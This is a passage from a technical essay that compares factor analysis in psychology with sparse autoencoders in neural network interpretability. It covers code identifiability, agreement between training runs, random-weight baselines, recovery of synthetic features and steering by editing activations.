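(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every v with at most 80 nonzero entries. Here δ measures how far D can stretch or shrink such a vector. If both codes reconstruct the activation to within a distance e, their reconstructions are at most 2e apart, so

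‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2e / √(1 − δ)

For a dictionary of two directions, δ is the absolute value of their cosine similarity. The codes can differ by at most about 3.2e when the cosine is 0.6, but by as much as 20e when it is 0.99, because the SAE can then shift activity from one latent to the other with little effect on the reconstruction.

### Stable dictionaries, unstable codes

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello prove that two SAEs can have the same dictionary but assign different codes to the same activation. The smallest case of their construction has four directions in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). An SAE limited to two active latents can reconstruct the activation (1, 1) from the first pair, with values of 1 and 1, or from the second pair, with values of 0.75 and 0.75. Both reconstructions are perfect, and the two codes have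 no active latent in common. A penalty on the sum of the latent values would favour the second code, but a TopK SAE limits only the number of active latents, which is the same for both codes. The proof shows that such dictionaries exist, but it doesn't show that training usually produces them.

Nobody can check the restricted isometry property for every set of 80 latents out of 4,096, so Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur in practice, meaning the latents active on one input together with those active on another. The theorem described earlier, that two accurate SAEs must nearly agree, requires this approximate condition among others. Any remaining differences between them shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

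The proof also assumes that the codes are varied enough. For example, no two latents can always occur together, which rules out cases like the text in which all the French was legal French. When the researchers translated the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, they found that one of their assumptions about variety was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one. The guarantee covers only the kind of data the SAEs were trained on.

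They then tested four kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, on three kinds of data with 768 dimensions. The artificial data came from 4,096 known directions. The real data were activations from Pythia-160M and from DINOv2, a network that represents images. The four designs were:

- an ordinary TopK SAE
- AbsTopK, which allows negative latent values
- AbsTopK with a penalty that discourages near-dependence among latents likely to be active together
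- the same model with an encoder that revises its code in five steps

For each design, they trained several SAEs from different random starting points and matched the latents of each pair of SAEs by direction. In the table, "directions" is the average cosine similarity between matched latents. "Codes" is the number of latents active in both codes divided by the number active in either.

| | Artificial: directions | Artificial: codes | Pythia: directions | Pythia: codes | DINOv2: directions | DINOv2: codes |
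|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| With penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| With penalty and five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

AbsTopK on the artificial data is the clearest case of a stable dictionary with unstable codes. The directions agreed closely, but the codes shared only about half of their active latents. When the researchers discarded the encoders and calculated codes from the same dictionaries with a form of matching pursuit, the codes' agreement rose to 0.91. The instability therefore came from the ordinary encoder, which was too crude here, rather than from the dictionary. The five-step encoder recovered nearly identical codes. TopK's poor result is partly due to the test, in which the true feature values could be negative.

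The results differed on real activations. Ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia had an agreement of 0.40, which means that two codes with 40 active latents each share about 23. AbsTopK raised this to about 31. The penalty improved agreement on DINOv2 but reduced it on Pythia. The five-step encoder reconstructed the activations best on both networks but had the least consistent codes. Matching pursuit's codes also agreed less than the SAEs' own codes.

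These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees agreement only as the error becomes small, because the errors on real activations were still substantial. But they show that modestly better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make the codes more stable. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, and add that 4,096 latents may be too few for these activations. There may also be no dictionary of this size that describes the activations as sparse sums, in which case there would be no correct code for the SAEs to agree on.

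Unstable codes matter for some purposes but not others. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a task identifiable if every equivalent version of a model yields the same result. Predicting the correlations among six tests is identifiable, but ranking pupils by general ability is not. Similarly, the four designs were almost equally good at detecting known concepts in Pythia, with accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909. A researcher who only wants a good detector can use whichever latents work in a particular SAE, but one who claims that the network represented a certain feature on a certain token needs the code itself to be reliable.

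### Factor scores and sparse codes compared

The analogy holds in that neither the loadings nor the dictionary necessarily determines the hidden values. An encoder always returns a single code, but that code may not match the true hidden values, just as the formula for ξ̂ always returns a single estimate that may differ from the true factor score.

However, the factor model's alternatives come from the unique factors, while an SAE's come from having more latents than dimensions. The factor model's alternatives form a continuous range with the best estimate in the middle, so averaging Guttman's two versions gives ξ̂, a sensible compromise. An SAE's alternatives can consist of entirely different sets of active latents. Averaging the two codes for the activation (1, 1) gives a code with four active latents, which exceeds the limit of two.

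Bartholomew's side could also dismiss Guttman's versions as artificial, because each contains a random part unrelated to the tests. Rival SAE codes are harder to dismiss, because each is calculated entirely from the activation, and there may be no basis in the activation alone for choosing between them.

However, anything later layers extract from an activation must be a function of that activation, whereas a pupil's ability may go beyond what the tests measure. If the network uses a feature stored in the activation, no hidden s can contribute to the value it uses. An interpretability researcher can examine how the later layers respond to the same activation, while a psychologist needs new tests to narrow down a pupil's general ability.

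## Do repeated runs agree, and do random baselines do worse?

A method can produce components that reflect the method itself rather than the data. Researchers can easily check for such artefacts by repeating the analysis to see whether the same components return, or by applying it to something random to see whether the results get worse. Psychologists used both tests long before SAEs existed, and learned how each can mislead.

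### Congruence between factors

To compare factors from two groups of people who took the same tests, psychologists usually calculate Tucker's congruence coefficient. If test i loads λᵢ on one factor and μᵢ on the other, the coefficient is

c = Σᵢ λᵢμᵢ / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σᵢ μᵢ²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine of the angle between the two columns of loadings, so it equals 1 when they are proportional. Analysts commonly take values from 0.85 to 0.94 to indicate fair similarity, and treat the factors as equal at 0.95 or more. These cut-offs are based on practitioners' judgments of how similar pairs of factors were. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* mentions other proposed cut-offs between 0.80 and 0.95 and describes most of them as rules of thumb. Significance tests help little, because a value below 0.80 can be significant even when the two factors are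 known to differ.

High congruence is also easy to get when all the loadings are positive. Suppose four tests load 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on a general factor in one group, and 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in another. The order is reversed, but the congruence coefficient is 2.20/2.30, or 0.96. Since almost all mental tests correlate positively, two general factors will usually look alike by this measure.

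### Matching latents across runs

The latents of two SAEs come in no common order, so researchers have to pair them before comparing them. They usually use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Cosine similarity has the same formula as Tucker's congruence coefficient, but is applied to columns of the dictionary instead of columns of loadings. To check whether a result repeats, psychologists normally test new people, while SAE researchers usually reuse the same activations and change only the random seed for training. This shows whether training settles on one dictionary, but not whether that dictionary would suit other text.

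Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted a latent as shared between two SAEs only if it had the same match when latents were paired by encoder weights and by dictionary directions, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both pairings. Under this strict rule, two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

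The share of latents with no counterpart in another run fell only slowly as runs were added. With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would never recur.

Many of the unshared latents were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given its description predicted where it was active with about 87% accuracy. Its cosine similarity with its partner in another SAE was only 0.10. However, latents that appeared in more runs tended to have better descriptions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a list of the features a model truly uses.

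Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They measure agreement as the average absolute cosine over all pairs, after choosing the best pairing π:

(1/m) max over π of Σᵢ |cos(dᵢ, d′π(i))|

where dᵢ and d′π(i) are the directions of paired latents, and m is the number of latents. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached 0.80 on Pythia-160M. Frequently active latents agreed best. The average cosine was 0.96 for those active on more than 26,700 tokens per million, but 0.51 for those active on fewer than 2.4. The cosines also tracked meaning. When a language model rated how similar the descriptions of paired latents were, pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

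### Why the figures differ

A share of 42% and an average cosine of 0.80 are not directly comparable. With an average of 0.80, all the latents would pass a cut-off of 0.7 if every pair had a cosine of 0.80, but only 75% would pass if three-quarters of the pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a cosine of 0.2. About 83% of Song and colleagues' pairs had a cosine above 0.58, which is still far more than 42%, although this cut-off is lower and is not applied to the encoder.

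Dictionary size probably explains part of the gap. Song and colleagues used half as many latents, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the dictionary grows. It also falls as more latents are active at once, and it rises with longer training. Song and colleagues also selected the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 shows what careful tuning can achieve rather than how well typical SAEs agree. In an earlier post, EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reported that about 53% of latents were shared.

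The two papers report opposite results on architecture. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, and they cite earlier work in which smaller ReLU SAEs shared over 90% of their latents. Song and colleagues compared seven SAE types on Pythia-160M and found that TopK and BatchTopK agreed most. They tuned each type for agreement, and their standard SAE scored lower partly because many of its latents were rarely active. The papers used different models, settings and measures, so their results don't show that either type is inherently more consistent.

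Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect agreement from TopK SAEs. Suppose that a dictionary has m latents with k active at a time, that reconstruction is perfect, and that no two codes give the same activation. A suitable set of

k · C(m, k)²

activations is then enough to determine the dictionary, up to the order and scale of its latents. Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from m. With 16 latents and three active, the formula gives 940,800. In an artificial test of that size, 50,000 activations were enough in practice, and TopK SAEs matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.97, against 0.63 for standard SAEs. But with 16,384 latents and 32 active, the formula gives about 10²⁰⁰, so the theorem cannot explain why SAEs trained on real activations agree.

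Runs can also disagree even when they find the right features. In another artificial test, SAEs with 160 latents recovered 80 true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreed with one another at only 0.77. The recovery score uses only the best latent for each true feature, while the agreement score includes the 80 surplus latents. Low agreement may therefore mean the dictionary is too large. Even when dictionaries agree closely, the codes may still be unstable.

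### Agreement on the wrong answer

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, tried to make runs agree by giving every latent a fixed place in the dictionary. In a Matryoshka SAE, latents within the same nested group can still swap places. An ordered SAE ends a nested dictionary at every latent, so the first latent has to be the most useful alone, the first two have to be the most useful pair, and so on.

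They tested the design on 100 artificial features in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time and some features much more common than others. The table gives average cosines after the best pairing.

| | Between runs | With the true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The ordered SAE did best on both measures. If two latents each have a cosine of c with a true feature, and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other should be about c². For ordered SAEs, 0.81² is 0.66, which matches the observed agreement. For TopK SAEs, 0.48² is only 0.23, but the runs agreed at 0.57. The Hungarian algorithm raises agreement between runs by matching similar latents, but it also raised the cosines with the true features this way. The TopK runs resembled one another more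 than they resembled the true features, so they must have made similar mistakes, perhaps by using several latents for the same common features. Song and colleagues had described agreement between runs as a practical lower bound on recovery, but agreement was higher than recovery in all three rows other than the ordered SAE's.

The gains were smaller on a real model, Gemma 2 2B. Ordered SAEs with 4,096 latents kept a more consistent order than Matryoshka SAEs, but their average agreement between runs was lower. Their agreement was higher only on the earliest latents, and Matryoshka SAEs with random groups overtook them somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents.

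We should expect runs to share mistakes, because they all minimise the same objective. For example, the sparsity penalty encourages absorption from every starting point. Principal component analysis is the extreme case, since it returns identical components every time it is run on the same data, but that agreement is no evidence that the components are real. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that recurrence alone does not validate a feature's meaning.

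SAEs can also agree because they were initialized from the same seed. Another group had matched latents between SAEs trained on adjacent layers of Gemma 2, using a public collection from Google DeepMind. The DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection began from the same seed, which may explain part of that match.

### Random theories and random data

In 1973 the psychologists John Horn and J. R. Knapp tested the evidence for Guilford's 120 abilities against a random baseline. Guilford's group had rotated their factors towards a target, a table of the loadings his theory predicted, and took the close match as support. Horn and Knapp rotated towards randomly generated theories instead, and found about as much support for those as for Guilford's.

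Target rotation can produce a fairly close match even to a meaningless target. With n tests and m factors, each rotated column is the weighted sum of the m unrotated columns that comes closest to its target. If the target is a random direction, the expected square of its congruence with the rotated column is m/n. With 40 tests and 15 factors, the congruence would typically be √(15/40), or about 0.61. The advantage gained by rotating toward the target shrinks when there are many tests per factor, and it disappears if the analyst fixes the zeros in advance and lets the model fail, as *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* did.

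Horn had already built a random baseline into factor analysis itself. His parallel analysis, published in 1965, helps an analyst decide how many factors to keep:

1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the observed correlation matrix. Each one is the variance that one principal component explains, and their average is 1.
2. Generate many sets of uncorrelated random scores, with the same numbers of people and tests, and calculate their eigenvalues.
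3. Keep a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than the average random eigenvalue in the same position.

Kaiser's older rule kept every component with an eigenvalue above 1. But even when tests are unrelated, their correlations in a sample are not exactly zero, and this pushes some eigenvalues above 1. For 20 unrelated tests and 100 people, the largest eigenvalue is typically close to 2, so someone using Kaiser's rule would keep components even though the tests share no factors.

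Parallel analysis can also keep too few factors. In the earlier example of three verbal and three arithmetic tests, whose factors correlate at 0.6, the two largest eigenvalues are 3.43 and 1.13. With 1,000 people, the second-largest eigenvalue from random data averages about 1.06, so the analyst would keep two factors. With 100 people, it averages about 1.18, so the analyst would keep only one, even though the tests measure two abilities. A component that doesn't beat a random baseline may therefore be real but too weak to detect with the available data.

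Researchers can also test a method on data whose underlying factors are known. Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of theory by means of factor analysis*, built an example in which a few simple factors explained the data perfectly. Factor analysis accounted for a large share of the variance but did not identify those factors.

This could happen with the six tests. If verbal and arithmetical ability correlated at 0.8 instead of 0.6, the second eigenvalue would fall to 0.74, and Kaiser's rule would keep only one component. That component would explain 64% of the variance but would match neither ability.

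Preacher and MacCallum answered Armstrong many years later. They urged researchers to abandon "Little Jiffy", a routine that combines principal components, Kaiser's rule and varimax, and presented an analysis to show the benefits of better choices. This is a fair defence of factor analysis, but it depends on analysts making those choices without knowing the true factors.

### Recovering known features

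In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a test like Armstrong's on SAEs. They created 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions and made about 20 active at a time. Every SAE had the right capacity, with 3,200 latents and the correct L0. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine above 0.8 with it.

In the simpler version, all the features were equally common, and TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK finding only 3 of the 3,200. An SAE can reconstruct much of an activation from 20 wrong directions because there are so many directions in so few dimensions.

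In the more realistic version, the features ranged from very rare to fairly common. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

These percentages count rare and common features equally. From the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, we can calculate that the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% produce almost 99%. The three weaker SAEs therefore found features that account for roughly half of the activity, and TopK found features that account for nearly all of it. This makes the results less poor, but it does not help a researcher looking for a rare feature, and it does not explain the failure when all the features were equally common.

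TopK's success may depend on the right settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another artificial test in which its recovery fell from 98.4% with 20 active latents to 23.4% with 50. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types on SynthSAEBench, where TopK matched the true features best and Matryoshka worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka SAEs the best of five types on the same benchmark. Neither ranking is secure, because the two studies used different measures and training settings.

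### SAEs with frozen random parts

The true features of a real network are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues turned to baselines. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and prevented some parts from learning:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random dictionary directions, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so that only the activation thresholds and the dictionary can adapt.
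- A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They included the soft-frozen version because they noticed that SAEs improve quickly while their directions barely move. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

The researchers scored each SAE on several standard tests. For interpretability, one language model described a latent and another used the description to predict which texts activated it. For probing, a classifier used one or five latents to detect a concept, such as the language of a text. For editing, they replaced latent values for one word with those for another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma, with an L0 of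 160.

| | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In the paper's main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability and trained SAEs scored 0.90. The frozen encoder did worse, but about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

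Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines "match" trained SAEs. The headline figures of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing come from different baselines, and no single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on every test. Across three repeated runs of each SAE, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing.

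The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because a cosine of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to gain a component of 0.6 along a feature that was perpendicular to the starting direction. The encoder also trains freely, so a latent could learn to detect a real feature without pointing along it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the starting directions have almost no chance of lying within 37 degrees of an arbitrary feature, but a latent may not need to be that close to score well. When they raised the required cosine to 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees, the score for probing with one latent fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the score for editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68. Because the scores fell so little under a much tighter limit, learned directions seem to matter less to them than one would expect.

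Another weakness of the editing test is that an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. The score averages whether the edit changed the intended fact and whether it left other facts alone, and an edit that does nothing fails the first part but passes the second. On Llama, one frozen JumpReLU SAE failed to learn at all. It explained none of the variance and its probing accuracy was exactly at chance, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. On Gemma, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is also only a little better than doing nothing.

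### SAEs on networks with random weights

Another baseline randomises the network instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For comparison, they replaced the models' weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, sometimes keeping the trained word embeddings, or used the weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained network a new random vector each time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

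A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used the descriptions to predict which tokens would activate them. In the largest model, latents from the trained and randomised networks scored similarly, while latents from the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

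Heap and colleagues suggest that the sparse structure may already exist in the input. If an embedding is a sparse sum of features, Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions change, but the code z stays the same. A real layer does more than multiply by a matrix, but in their toy experiments small random networks with ReLUs seemed to preserve the sparsity and sometimes increase it. A random network can therefore contain a direction for the word "dog" without having learned anything about dogs. Some of the structure comes from the text, which supports the prediction that SAEs would find readable latents in untrained networks.

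Trained and randomised networks still had different kinds of latents. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread across tokens. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represented more abstract properties. In randomised networks it stayed low, with most latents responding to one token or a few. A latent that responds to a single token is easy to describe, so it can get a high interpretability score without representing anything the network has learned.

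### Bad metrics or bad features?

SAEs can be defended on the grounds that these results discredit the metrics but not necessarily the features. A metric that scores an SAE and a random baseline alike may be unable to detect a real difference between them. Both research groups accept this defence. Korznikov and colleagues call their work "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs", and Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained networks.

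This defence is sound as far as it goes, but researchers had used high interpretability and probing scores as evidence that latents were real features. If half-random SAEs score almost as well, those scores lose most of their value as evidence, just as good fit is weak evidence for a bifactor model that also fits random data. The tests on artificial data are harder to explain away because they compare latents directly with the true features. A defender has to argue that real activations are easier to decompose than Korznikov and colleagues' artificial ones, or that a better type of SAE would succeed.

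It also matters which part is random. In the frozen SAEs, the activations still come from a trained network, so they contain information about languages or sentiment. Among more than 70,000 random directions, some will happen to track these concepts, so a good probing score shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the SAE has divided it correctly. Heap and colleagues' baseline instead tests whether the network had to learn anything for the latents to look meaningful.

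Some comparisons favour trained networks. One is the wider spread of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing networks in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained weights than from random ones. They suggest that chess may differ from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be sparse in the input. In Zhao and colleagues' rotation test, CLIP's representations of photographs also beat a random baseline.

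## What interventions add

The direct way to test whether a component does anything is to change it and see what follows. Repeated runs and random baselines cannot show that it has an effect. Researchers can change a component in a neural network, but nobody knows how to do the same with g. A psychologist would have to raise one pupil's general ability without changing the pupil's other abilities, then check whether all the test scores rose in proportion to their loadings. Schooling and practice don't allow this because they change many abilities at once. Psychologists have mostly had to work from differences between people who took the same tests.

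### What measuring a factor assumes

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that anyone who uses a factor model to measure people has to be a realist about the factor. One of their arguments is that an estimate can be wrong only if there is a fact about what it estimates. A psychologist may estimate that John is more intelligent than Jane, and the model gives the probability that this is wrong, which assumes there is a fact about which of them is more intelligent.

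They also consider whether g explains test scores or only summarises them. In a factor model, the factor explains the scores, whereas socioeconomic status, like an economic index, only summarises measures such as income and education. If g were only a summary, it would make no sense to treat adaptive tests as measures of one ability, because they give different people different questions.

These arguments show what psychologists assume, but not that the assumption is true. Borsboom and colleagues themselves cite a demonstration in which a researcher treated people's coin tosses as test answers, and the tosses fitted the Rasch model perfectly. A conventionalist can also accept the arguments and use factor analysis only to summarise scores, but can then no longer claim to measure anything with it.

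### Differences between people

Even if g is real, it may not be part of anyone's thinking. Borsboom and colleagues accept that differences in g could cause differences in scores between groups of people, but not that Einstein's g caused his answers. Suppose Einstein has to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. General intelligence describes how Einstein differs from other people and is not one of the steps he took to reach the answer.

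The factor structure of one person's scores over time can also differ from the structure of differences between people. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations in which one person's scores followed a one-factor model over time, another's followed a two-factor model, and so on. When the researchers compared everyone at a single moment, a model with one or two factors fitted extremely well, even if most individuals had some other structure.

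Height has the same effect within a person as between people. Someone who puts on platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller person. To find out whether a psychological factor is like height, Borsboom and colleagues recommend testing one person many times and comparing the results with the factors found between people. They think states such as mood might be like height, but expect most psychological attributes to have different structures in different people.

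It isn't even clear what setting someone's g would mean. Borsboom (2015) explains in *What is causal about individual differences?* that a g score of 1 means only that 84% of the population scores lower. We could therefore lower John's score from 1 to 0 either by changing John or by raising the population average by one standard deviation. Smoking is different, because whether John smokes doesn't depend on anyone else. Borsboom doesn't think interventions that shift the population average are a sensible basis for psychology, but he points out that the factor model doesn't rule them out.

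Setting an SAE latent is better defined than setting a psychometric factor, because the latent's value on a token comes from that token's activation. Every token also passes through the same weights, whereas people have different brains. But researchers fit the dictionary to differences between tokens, so a latent can still describe those differences without being a step in the computation, as the "giraffe" latent does in the imaginary network that draws animals from fifty attributes.

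### Construct validity

Psychologists who could not manipulate an attribute developed the idea of construct validity, which concerns whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of it. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that an attribute is defined by its relations to other attributes. Scores on a reasoning test, for example, should relate to working memory and processing speed as the theory predicts. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane asked instead whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of the scores.

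The third account, from *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores.

Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models, partly because researchers can give the same model many more tests than a human volunteer could take. He thinks the causal account is currently too demanding. Interpretability research has found mechanisms for narrow things, such as representing the Golden Gate Bridge or doing addition, but not for a complex ability such as reasoning.

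Checking many predicted correlations can reveal a bad test, but it is a weak substitute for an intervention, because overlapping bonds or abilities that help one another grow can produce the same correlations as a common cause. The causal definition requires evidence that distinguishes a common cause from these alternatives, but nobody knows how to collect it for g.

### Editing an activation

In a neural network, a researcher can change an activation h along any direction d of length 1 and let the later layers run as usual. There are three basic edits:

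- Adding the direction gives h + αd, where α sets the strength.
- Removing it gives h − (d·h)d.
- Swapping in the value from another input, with activation h*, gives h + (d·h* − d·h)d.

Researchers can add an SAE latent's dictionary direction to a model's activations, which they call steering. They then compare the model's behaviour with and without the edit, as *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) describes.

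Another method, clamping, sets one latent to a fixed value α. Simply replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction would also delete everything the SAE fails to reconstruct, which could change the output by itself. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore add the reconstruction error back. The edited activation is then

h + (α − z_f)d_f

where z_f is the latent's original value and d_f its direction. Clamping is therefore the same as adding the direction, with a strength that depends on how active the latent already was.

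Even if we keep the error, a large edit can produce an activation that the network would never reach by itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend using values that occur naturally, comparing the edit with others of the same size, and measuring effects on unrelated behaviour.

### SAE latents against simpler methods

The best-known result against SAEs comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether a method can make a model include a given concept in its answers. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall. Prompting worked best, followed by finetuning, and SAEs were not competitive.

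SAEs also did badly at controlling which language Llama 3.1 8B answers in. Lamsiyah and colleagues report CLaS-Bench results for a simple baseline, the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation for one class of text from the average for another. It scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two versions edited different layers, 20 and 25, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

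Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that AxBench's evaluation of SAEs relied on poor labels for their latents, which earlier researchers had produced by asking language models to describe them. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to user-chosen tags from Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, from 100 to 575, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all latents.

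With these changes, SAE steering on several forums scored about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of finetuning. Prompting still had the best overall score, but SAE steering scored nearly as high on the rating for including the concept. Leaving out the part of the selection procedure that favoured latents with a strong effect on the output made only a modest difference. Latents chosen for what they detect therefore also tended to produce it, which is the most favourable finding for realists.

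The comparison with LoRA is less secure because the LoRA score came from Wu and colleagues' original concepts. Prompting did better with the new labels than with the old ones, perhaps because the new ones were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. The results also describe the best-matching latents, not typical ones.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that steering with a single SAE latent beat the difference in means on mathematical reasoning and matched it on IF-Eval, which tests instruction following. Steering at a constant strength often made the model repeat one word, so Xie reduced the strength from token to token. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites a subtler side effect from earlier work, in which SAE steering improved the intended safety behaviour but damaged unrelated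 capabilities.

All these contests measure usefulness, which is only loosely related to whether a latent is a real component. A prompt can draw on the whole network, so it could outperform even a perfectly identified feature. A latent can also fail because it was mislabeled or because the intervention strength was badly chosen. High scores also call for caution, since SAEs with frozen random parts did fairly well on some editing tests.

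### Detecting a feature and acting on it

The direction that best detects a feature often differs from the direction along which the feature acts. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two sensors. The first records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The brain signal changes only the first reading, so it acts along (1, 0). The best detector subtracts the second reading from the first to remove the heartbeat, so its weights are (1, −1). Someone who read these weights as a map of the brain signal would wrongly conclude that it reaches both sensors.

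The same thing happens when two features in a network have overlapping directions. Suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The direction (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to B's, so it detects A without any interference from B. But

(0.8, −0.6) = 1.25 × (1, 0) − 0.75 × (0.6, 0.8)

Steering by one unit along this detector raises A by 1.25 and lowers B by 0.75. Steering along (1, 0) changes only A.

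When two features' values are correlated, the best linear detector for one can also put weight on the other's direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. Suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0), feature B has the direction (0, 1), both have variance 1, and they correlate at 0.6. Each coordinate also contains independent noise with variance 1. Because the noise makes A hard to read from the first coordinate alone, the best linear detector for A also uses B as evidence. Its weights are the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix multiplied by the vector of the activations' covariances with A, (1, 0.6). The table scales each direction so that steering along it raises A by 1.

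| Direction | Vector | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| The direction along which A acts | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The best linear detector of A | (1, 0.37) | 0.37 |
| The difference in means, if A is either present or absent | (1, 0.6) | 0.6 |

The first row corresponds to the pattern matrix of oblique factor analysis, which gives A's own effect. The last row corresponds to the structure matrix, which also includes the effects of factors correlated with A.

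Haufe and colleagues give a formula for converting a detector into what they call an activation pattern. For a single feature, the formula multiplies the detector by the covariance matrix of the data. In this example the result is (1, 0.6) rather than (1, 0), because the pattern for A includes everything that correlates with A. To recover (1, 0), an analyst would have to know about B and hold it constant.

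Jørgensen and Hansen apply the distinction to SAEs. The encoder's weights are for detecting a feature, so a researcher who wants to steer the feature should use its dictionary direction. This works if the dictionary is right. But if a latent has absorbed part of a correlated feature through hedging, steering with its direction will still change both features.

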